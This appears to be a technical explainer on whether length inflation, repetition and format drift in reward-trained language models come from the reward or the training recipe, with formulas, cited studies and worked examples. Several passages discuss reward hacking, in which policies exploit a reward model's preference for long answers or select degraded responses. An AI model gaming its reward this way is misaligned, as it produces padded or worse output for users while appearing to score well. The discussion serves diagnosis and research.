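# Whether degeneration in reward-trained language models comes from the reward or from the optimisation recipe

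## What goes wrong, and which parts of training could be to blame?

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to continue text and, in most cases, to follow instructions. Developers give the model thousands of prompts, score its answers, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. The *reward* is whatever assigns the scores. It may be a *verifiable reward*, which is a program that checks a final answer or runs a unit test, or a *reward model*, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

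Reward training sometimes makes a language model's answers too long or repetitive, or makes them drift from the required format, language or style. *Degeneration* means any of these problems when it appears or grows during reward training. The cause may be the reward, the *recipe* (everything that turns scores into weight updates), a mixture of the two, or something else.

In a typical run, reported in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. They trained it for 400 steps on prompts from a public collection of chat comparisons, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model. The policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers in pairs, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, its average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens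 (words or pieces of words), while its win rate, which is corrected for length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but the obvious reading is that the Arena-Hard-Auto judge, whose scores were not corrected for length, favoured longer answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the degeneration to the reward model, because such models tend to score long answers higher and the policy exploited that. This is plausible, but their run alone cannot establish it. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen3-4B against the same reward model with a different algorithm for 1,000 steps, during which average length rose only from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. Comparing the two runs cannot show whether the reward model or the recipe was responsible, because they differ in about half a dozen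 respects besides the algorithm. For example, Weng and colleagues used other prompts and benchmarks, and they counted the model's private reasoning as part of its length, so their answers were already long before training began.

People who run such training often encounter this kind of puzzle. In *What Broke & Why*, a book-length record of failed runs on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and complains that researchers leave their failures out of published papers.

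### One training step

A fault could enter at several points in a training step. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy writes several responses, called *rollouts*, to each one. The reward scores every rollout. The trainer then subtracts a baseline, such as the average score for the same prompt, from each score. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better than expected the rollout did. The advantages enter a loss function, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights slightly to lower the loss. The next step starts from the changed policy.

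The rule underneath is the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it as

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Moving the weights along $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ makes that token more likely. $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens, and $\hat g$ is the resulting estimate of the gradient. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

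The reward usually scores a whole response. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every token in the response receives the same advantage unless the algorithm has a separate way to divide the credit. Without one, a redundant sentence in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

Sampling is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. The policy then drifts away from the version that wrote them, and Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated steps on the plain objective often produce destructively large updates. Their algorithm, PPO, limits the damage by *clipping*:

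$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the rollout. The clip function restricts this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%, because the objective is then flat. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The minimum preserves the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way, so later updates can still correct the mistake. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average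 normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit.

PPO estimates its baseline with a second large network, the value function. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and lets a group of rollouts serve as their own baseline. For a prompt $q$, the old policy writes $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and the objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_{i}\right)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]\Big\}\right]$$

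with

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The expectation $\mathbb E$ runs over prompts and sampled groups, $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the PPO ratio for its $t$-th token. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two of the four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all four score the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

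The factor $1/|o_i|$ is *length normalisation*, and it can itself make answers longer or shorter. The last term is the *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Many trainers of reasoning models set $\beta$ to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the penalty is needed with a reward model, which is accurate only near the text it learned from, but not with a program that checks answers, which works equally well on any text.

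Each of these symbols involves a choice, so two runs that both "used GRPO" can differ considerably. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question with $\beta=0.04$. Li and colleagues sampled eight with $\beta=0.001$, which makes the KL penalty one fortieth as strong. They also list a batch and a mini-batch of the same size, 128, which implies one update per batch unless they went over it more than once. On the first update the ratio is 1 for every token, so clipping probably did almost nothing in their run. Their printed objective also omits the factor $1/|o_i|$.

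### Measuring the symptoms

Length is the easiest symptom to count, but the usual figure, average tokens per response, can mislead unless correct and incorrect answers are measured separately. *R²PO* (2026) compares two stages of one GRPO run on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Between step 100 and the later checkpoint, correct answers stayed at about 212 tokens while incorrect ones went from 281 to 295. The sample is small, with few wrong answers, but a single average would have blurred this difference. Incorrect answers were also longer at both stages, which is common, so a fall in accuracy alone can raise the overall average. If accuracy on such problems dropped from 80% to 60% while correct and incorrect answers stayed at 212 and 281 tokens, the average would still rise from about 226 to about 240.

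Average response length should be reported with the share of responses that hit the token limit, because a response that would never have ended is counted as only as long as the limit. Truncation also affects the correct-answer rate, since a response cut off mid-sentence is usually scored as wrong, however good its reasoning. *CodeReasoner* (2025) calls this share the "clipping ratio" (unrelated to PPO's clipping) and reports that it fell to 5% over a GRPO run on code reasoning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports falling median lengths for two models and suggests that shorter responses may help them finish within the token budget. This explanation is untested, as the paper did not measure truncation, format compliance or accuracy among finished answers.

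Longer output is not always a fault, because hard problems can need long reasoning. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made this style of training famous, thought its answers grew steadily longer because it was learning to think for longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues are sceptical, partly because they found that more frequent self-reflection in the model's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Length can also fall during training, as it did in *CodeReasoner* while the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8.

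Whether longer answers are a sign of degeneration depends on whether the extra tokens improve them, and that can differ between tasks for the same model. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, its answers shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. On the easier MATH500 set, its answers grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Only the change on MATH500 looks like degeneration. In open-ended chat, no program can check the answer, so degeneration has to be judged with a quality measure that corrects for length, and even then the result can be mixed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the opening run, AlpacaEval answers grew from 778 to 1,670 tokens, but the length-corrected win rate still rose by 3.3 points.

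Repetition needs its own measure, because a long proof and a stuck loop may have the same token count. The standard tool is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive tokens. The repetition rate of a response is the share of its n-grams that have already occurred earlier in it:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word is one token, the text "the cat sat the cat sat" has four 3-grams, of which three are distinct, so its repetition rate is 0.25. Ordinary prose often repeats short n-grams and mathematics repeats whole expressions, so it makes sense to compare the rate with the starting model's on the same prompts, using a fairly large *n*, and to check the worst responses as well as the average. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) studies a related method, on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's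 own text token by token. Repetitive tokens were extremely rare until the failure began. Then response length jumped towards the limit, and the student's own log-probabilities rose sharply. This combination helps identify looping, because the policy finds looped text very easy to predict.

A program checks each response against the format stated in the prompt, and the format violation rate is the share of responses that fail. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, for instance, require the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, with the final result in a box. This check should stay separate from the check for correctness, because many rewards rely on an extractor, a piece of code that finds the final answer in the text, and a right answer in the wrong format is then scored as wrong. Verma lists the extractor and the format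 reward among the first things to inspect when the reward stays at zero. Changes of language or style are harder to detect with rules. Investigators can run a language detector, or use a judge model to compare the readability of two responses, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did in *Ring-Zero* for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Where the reward ends and the recipe begins

Asking whether the reward or the recipe caused a symptom assumes that the two can be separated, and the literature separates them only roughly. *DeepSeekMath* splits every training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that converts the reward into the size of the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues distinguish changes in length driven by the reward from those caused by a preference within the loss function. Neither scheme precisely classifies the components in between, which trainers may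 put in the scoring code or the update code, whichever is more convenient.

A workable convention classifies each training component by its effect, regardless of where it sits in the code. A component belongs to the reward if it can change which of two responses to the same prompt ranks higher, by score or by advantage. It belongs to the recipe if it changes only how strongly or by what route the update acts. Length normalisation is therefore part of the recipe, because two correct answers of different lengths keep equal advantages under it, even though their tokens receive updates of different sizes.

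A length penalty falls on the reward's side, though penalties differ in how much they can reorder. The reward that Liu, Yin and colleagues use adds three parts: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for the right format, and a deduction that starts near the token limit and reaches 0.3 at the limit itself. A correct answer in the wrong format that just fits under the limit scores 0.7, which still beats a short, tidy, wrong answer at 0.5. Length can reorder answers of equal correctness and no others. A second design, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes, guarantees this by its form:

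$$R=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\cdot\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to that prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so when $\alpha$ is at most 1, correct answers always score above zero and wrong answers score zero.

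Adjusting scores for length is riskier when the scores are graded rather than pass or fail. Weng and colleagues applied the multiplicative length adjustment from Li and colleagues to the same stored groups of responses, once with fine-grained quality scores and once with those scores reduced to pass or fail. The adjustment changed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with graded scores, compared with 0.30% with pass-or-fail scores. Each change of sign meant that training would have suppressed a response it would otherwise have reinforced, or the reverse. Graded scores within a group often lie close together, and a length adjustment also moves the group average, so a response that was slightly above average can end up below it even if its own score doesn't change.

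Weng and colleagues' remedy is a borderline case for the convention. They compute advantages from quality alone, then add a bonus for shorter responses whose advantage is already positive. The bonus never changes an advantage's sign, and its code is in the update step. But it can give a concise good answer a higher advantage than a slightly better long one, so by the convention it is part of the reward.

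The KL penalty can fall on either side. In GRPO it is a separate term of the loss, the advantages never see it, and it counts as recipe. In the usual form of PPO the trainer subtracts it from the score, token by token:

$$r_t=r_\varphi(q,o_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score. That can reorder responses. Say two answers score 1.0 and 0.9, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the log-ratios add up to 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The deductions are 0.20 and 0.05, and the second answer now leads by 0.85 to 0.80. Because the deduction adds up over tokens, it also tends to grow with length. The convention is a little artificial here, since both versions aim to keep the policy near the reference. Still, anyone who moves the KL term from the score to the loss has changed the ranking of responses,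 and should not describe the experiment as a change of recipe alone.

Truncated answers can also be handled through either the reward or the recipe. Lambert recommends running the reward model only on responses that end with the end-of-text token and penalising those that hit the length limit, because reward models give unpredictable scores to text that breaks off. Such a penalty, or a score of zero, belongs to the reward because it ranks an unfinished answer below a finished one of equal merit. A trainer can instead leave truncated responses out of the update. This is filtering, which belongs to the recipe because it does not rate the responses as better or worse.

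Score normalisation mostly belongs to the recipe as well. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the order within the group, though Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the division gives extra weight to questions where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer from each reward-model score, then pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that compresses extreme values. This also keeps the order of any two responses to a prompt. But it can change which *policy* earns the higher average, because it shrinks the reward for occasional brilliant answers, and a convention based on comparing two responses at a time doesn't capture that change. Normalising several components separately before adding them up can change the order of responses. For example, if nearly every response in a group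 passes the format check, dividing by the tiny standard deviation greatly increases the weight of format.

Changing the reward alone can change how response length develops during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove responses towards zero length. The full design, which includes a length penalty, held length steady, and removing only that penalty made length explode. A format bonus can also affect length. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), responses quickly shortened during training on a sequence puzzle when only the answer earned reward, but stayed near the starting model's length when the format earned reward as well.

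### Suspects outside both

Some failures are present before the first update. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt templates, the fixed wording around each question. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with its own model family's template, and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's. If a run starts with the DeepSeek-R1 template, the policy will spend many steps recovering from it, and the early curves will reflect that recovery more than the reward. The same group found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Testing the starting model with the exact training template takes little compute and shows which behaviours were present before training.

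The training prompts can determine whether responses get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained one vision-language model with one algorithm on two sets of data. Response length collapsed when they used only a broad collection of visual reasoning questions, and grew when they added a set of harder mathematics problems. The mix of prompts can also shift unintentionally during a run. Some recipes discard prompts that the policy answers correctly every time, and *NGRPO* (2025) attributes the longer training responses under two such methods to the harder problems that remain. On a fixed evaluation set, the answers from one of the two, DAPO, got steadily shorter. The training curve alone would have suggested the opposite, which is a strong reason to measure symptoms on prompts that never change.

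The token limit affects what all of these measurements can show. *DeepSeekMath* used a training limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Li and colleagues allowed their chat models 4,096 tokens in training and 8,192 in evaluation, so a policy whose responses had been reaching the training limit could write longer ones in evaluation. When unfinished answers receive zero reward, a tight limit also acts as an implicit length penalty. Tang and colleagues raised the limit in stages during training, and under such a schedule some of the growth in length is due to the rising limit.

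The last possible cause is the software. Training usually uses one program to sample responses and another to compute updates. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and this *training-inference mismatch* can destabilise a run. The code may also differ from the published formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues inspected several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective contains no such division. The name of an algorithm in a report is therefore weak evidence of which loss was used. When outputs change after a switch to a faster sampler, Verma first compares its probabilities with those of the slower version at higher numerical precision, before changing the reward or the recipe.

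## What would it mean for the reward, or for the recipe, to be the cause?

The claim that the reward caused a degeneration can mean that the degenerate behaviour scores so highly under the reward that even a flawless optimiser would produce it. It can also mean that a different reward would have reduced or eliminated the behaviour. Both claims are often true together, but either can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

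### Would a perfect optimiser do the same?

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) describes a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands less well than a human pilot. The engineers don't know whether to work on the reward or on the learning algorithm. Ng advises scoring both landings with the reward. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the algorithm didn't find the better one. If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward needs work. Ng calls this the Optimization Verification test and recommends repeating it over many errors to see which fault is more common.

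*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example small enough that a perfect optimiser's behaviour can be computed exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach the opposite corner, where it receives a reward of 10. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, and falling into either of two pits ends the episode with a reward that is normally −10. The agent uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how valuable each move is in each cell. When Jueng changed the pit reward to +5, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten runs, and it did the same at +20.

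The two results look the same, but their causes are opposite. The nearest pit is four moves from the start and the goal is eight. Payments lose 5% of their value with each move of delay, so the best possible returns are

$$V_{\text{pit}}=0.95^3R-0.1\,(1+0.95+0.95^2)\approx0.857R-0.285,\qquad V_{\text{goal}}\approx6.38$$

where $R$ is what the pit pays. At $R=5$ the pit is worth about 4.0, so a perfect optimiser would go to the goal. The learner is at fault: the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent hardly ever gets far enough to find out about the goal. At $R=20$ the pit is worth 16.86, and the agent is doing exactly what the reward pays for. The two routes break even at $R=7.774$. Jueng admits to having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly written reward.

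Ng's comparison leads to the same two conclusions here and requires only one good route to the goal, not the optimum. It is less reliable when there are more than two options. A reward might score a concise answer above a rambling one, and a flattering answer above both. A policy that rambles has then failed to maximise the reward, but a perfect optimiser would write the flattering answer rather than the concise one.

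### The optimum for a language model

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, but the optimum has a known form. The usual objective is the expected score minus the KL penalty, with the starting model as the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a whole response. Among all possible distributions, the one that maximises this is

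$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Putting $\pi^*$ into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging yields

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\left(\log Z(x)-D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]\right)$$

The optimum is therefore unique, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

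The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that small differences in score therefore become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta=0.2$, a lead of 0.2 multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. At $\beta=0.001$, the nominal strength in Li and colleagues' chat run, a lead of only 0.01 would multiply them by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude that a loss of variety can be the correct solution to the objective, whichever algorithm the trainer uses.

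At the optimum, two responses with equal scores keep their original relative odds, whatever $\beta$ is. If a pass-or-fail reward gives 1 to both short and long correct answers, and the long ones become relatively more likely during training, the optimum does not explain the change. Ng nevertheless counts a tie against the reward, because the better output does not score higher.

The formula also gives a forecast of response length before any training. An investigator samples $N$ responses to a prompt from the starting model, scores them, and takes a weighted average of their lengths:

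$$\hat L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,|y_i|,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

This is self-normalised importance sampling. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes it for language models and notes that the estimate is biased and that its quality depends on how well the samples match the target distribution.

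The table works through an invented case with four sampled responses, two possible rewards, and $\beta=0.2$. The plain average length is 250 tokens.

| Length in tokens | Score under reward A | Weight under A | Score under reward B | Weight under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 0.6 | 48% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 9% | 0 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 24% | 0 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.6 | 64% | 0.6 | 48% |
| **Forecast mean** | | **349** | | **250** |

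Suppose training then raises the average response length from 250 to 350. Under reward A, a perfect optimiser would have produced much the same increase. Under reward B, the increase needs another explanation, even though the longest response has the highest score.

The forecast is simpler for a pass-or-fail reward with little or no KL penalty. Dymetman points out that with no penalty, every distribution that contains only correct answers is equally good, so the optimum doesn't fix a length. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, however, $\pi^*$ approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, so the forecast is the average length of the starting model's correct samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a reason to use this forecast even without a penalty. It proves that policy-gradient training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy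 closest to the starting model, under conditions that include a convex set of possible policies. Neural networks don't generally meet that condition, but in the paper's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO without a KL penalty stayed closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did at the same accuracy.

The averaging has to be done separately for each prompt, because wrong answers come disproportionately from hard problems, where correct answers also tend to be long. Pooling all correct answers would give easy problems too much weight and predict a drop in length that no optimiser would produce.

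There is some evidence that forecasts built on this theory can match real training. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines policies already trained on separate rewards to predict the result of training on a mixture of those rewards. For mathematics rewards that mixed correctness with length, its predictions came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy and 15 tokens of the mean length of a policy actually trained on the mixture. The best single policy could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. However, the models were small, and the component policies came from the same recipe as the target. If that recipe itself lengthens answers, the predictions could reproduce that effect, so a close match does not rule out the recipe as a cause.

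### Selecting without training

Best-of-*n* sampling is a related check that doesn't require updating weights or choosing $\beta$. It draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the kept responses get longer as $n$ grows, the reward favours length among the responses the model already writes, and the clipping rule and step size cannot be the cause. In the invented example, if the four responses are equally likely, best-of-4 averages 362 tokens under reward A, close to the 349 from reweighting. Under reward B, with ties broken at random, the average stays at 250.

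This closeness has a theoretical basis. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-*n* approaches the optimum of the KL-constrained problem in a simplified setting, with $n$ growing exponentially in the length of the response. In practice $n$ is limited, and so is the distance that selection can cover. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that

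$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right]\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the kept responses. Earlier papers had treated this as an equality, but the true distance can be much smaller. With two equally likely responses, it never exceeds $\log 2\approx0.69$, however large $n$ is. Even 1,000 samples cannot take the policy further than 5.9 on this scale, and reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Best-of-*n* is therefore better at showing which way a reward pushes than how far a long run will go.

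Selection alone can make answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on 800 prompts, each with 12,600 stored responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The experimenters selected responses with imperfect reward models and judged them with a separate "gold" scorer that stood in for true quality. As they selected from more samples, the gold score rose and then fell in some settings, and fell from the start in others. The effect was stronger when the reward models had learned from noisy labels. Nobody updated the policy, so the training recipe could not have caused the decline. The gold scorer measured quality rather than length, but plotting the average length of the selected responses against the number of samples would test a suspected length bias in the same way.

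### Where the forecast breaks down

Reweighting can fail without any obvious sign when a few samples carry nearly all the weight. A common check is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 2.1 out of 4 in the example under reward A. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the forecast to 398 tokens and cuts the effective sample size to 1.04, so the forecast is practically the length of a single response. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about $\exp(D_{\text{KL}}[\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}])$ samples. That is about 20 samples per prompt for a divergence of 3 and about 22,000 for a divergence of 10. *PosteriorBench* (2026) reports that errors in estimating the probability of an event from language-model samples had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a version of this divergence.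 With too few samples, such an estimate is likely to be too low.

Responses missing from the sample are a worse problem. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that reweighting cannot give probability to a response that has none under the starting model. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a finite sample in effect assigns zero to every response it misses. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the starting model writes a certain repetitive loop once in a million responses, and that the reward scores it 3 points above everything else. At $\beta=0.2$ its odds rise by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, and the loop makes up about 77% of responses at the optimum. A sample of a thousand responses from the starting model would almost certainly not include it. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which they have not tested on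 rare failures.

Investigators can partly cover this gap by writing suspicious responses themselves, such as padded answers and loops, and scoring them. They can also use rollouts from the policy that went wrong to estimate its objective $J_\beta$, which is the average, over its own responses, of the score minus $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For the starting model the second term is zero. Suppose the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.65 in training, the log-ratio averages 4, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The objective has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, so training has lowered the quantity it was meant to maximise. This proves that optimisation failed, although the true optimum might still be long or repetitive.

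A policy can also score close to the maximum and still differ greatly from $\pi^*$. Dymetman illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and almost preserves the starting model's proportions among correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. When $\beta$ is small enough, the second has the higher objective. If a network can't represent $\pi^*$ and training instead produces something like the second policy, average length depends on which answer that policy favours, so the forecast can be too high or too low.

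The training algorithm may also have a different optimum. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that the policies GRPO converges to do not follow the exponential formula. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. As a policy concentrates on one output, that deviation shrinks, and the KL penalty loses weight relative to the reward. The division also removes the scale of the reward, so doubling every score under reward A leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, even though it moves the forecast from 349 to 384 tokens. Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies from such recipes moved about equally far from the starting model whatever the reward, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of their predictions to match.

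The $\beta$ in a configuration file is therefore a poor guide to the $\beta$ the formula needs. It is safer to compute the forecast for a range of values and focus on the one whose predicted KL divergence matches that of the trained policy. Under reward A, the forecast is 275 tokens at $\beta=1$ and 398 at $\beta=0.05$. A KL penalty in the loss is part of the recipe, so the lengthening attributed to reward A depends on a recipe setting.

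### Cause as a difference between runs

Someone with a failing run usually wants to know what to change. The answer depends on how the same training would go with another reward, another recipe, or both. Suppose the reward scores long answers too highly and the recipe has a separate fault that also makes answers longer. In this table, "repaired" means that the trainer has replaced the faulty part with one particular alternative. The mean lengths are invented.

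| | Faulty recipe | Repaired recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty reward** | 1,400 tokens | 700 tokens |
| **Repaired reward** | 900 tokens | 500 tokens |

Repairing the reward saves 500 tokens if the recipe is still faulty, but only 200 if someone has already repaired the recipe. Repairing the recipe saves 700 tokens under the faulty reward and 400 under the repaired one. The difference is the *interaction*:

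$$(1400-900)-(700-500)=300$$

The total excess is 900 tokens. The faulty reward alone adds 200, the faulty recipe alone adds 400, and the other 300 appear only when both faults are present. Because of those 300 tokens, the reward's share of the excess can correctly be measured as either 56% or 22%, depending on which fault is repaired first. Repairing the reward first removes 500 tokens, but if the recipe is repaired first, only 200 are left for the reward repair to remove.

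A common compromise is to average over the two orders:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{500+200}{2}=350,\qquad\text{recipe}=\frac{700+400}{2}=550$$

These figures, known in game theory as Shapley values, add up to 900 and treat both parts alike. They give each part half of the 300 shared tokens, which is a reasonable accounting rule but not a finding from the runs. A report that gives the averaged shares should also give all four cells, because a trainer who can make only one repair needs to know that repairing the reward alone saves 500 tokens and repairing the recipe alone saves 700.

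The interaction also depends on the scale. The faulty reward adds 500 tokens under the faulty recipe and 200 under the repaired one, but in ratios it multiplies length by 1.56 and 1.40, which is a much milder difference. Tokens are the natural unit for calculating costs, while ratios are better for comparing models whose answers start at different lengths.

Interactions can be negative, in which case testing one repair at a time can be badly misleading. Suppose either fault alone is enough to drive every answer to a limit of 1,400 tokens. Three cells of the table would then contain 1,400, and the fourth, with both faults repaired, would contain 500. Repairing only the reward would change nothing, and neither would repairing only the recipe. An investigator who stopped there would conclude that neither was a cause, although together they account for the entire excess. Crossed experiments,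 covered later, train every combination because the fourth cell is needed to detect this. Each cell also needs repeated runs, since a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

Jueng's gridworld fits the same kind of table if we treat value iteration, which computes the optimal policy exactly, as the perfect recipe. With the pit at its normal −10, both Q-learning and value iteration reach the goal. With the pit at +20, both end in the pit, so the reward accounts for the whole effect. At +5, only Q-learning ends in the pit, and either restoring the original reward or using a better optimiser would fix the problem. In the table, this effect is entirely an interaction between the edited reward and the imperfect learner. The perfect-optimiser test attributes it to the learner alone because the test holds the reward fixed.

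The tests can also disagree when a repair offsets the cause of a problem without removing it. If the recipe lengthens answers under a reward that does not depend on length, adding a length penalty will probably shorten them. Comparing the runs will then correctly show that changing the reward helped, but this does not imply that the original reward favoured long answers. Scoring the starting model's short and long answers under that reward would show that it did not.

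## When does the reward pay for length?

A reward favours length when longer answers to the same prompt tend to score higher. Reward models often have this bias, which usually comes from their training data.

### How a reward model comes to favour long answers

To train a reward model on preference pairs, developers adjust its scores $r$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\right)$$

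where $y^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the other one, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Any feature that helps to predict the label will earn some score, whether or not it was the reason for the label.

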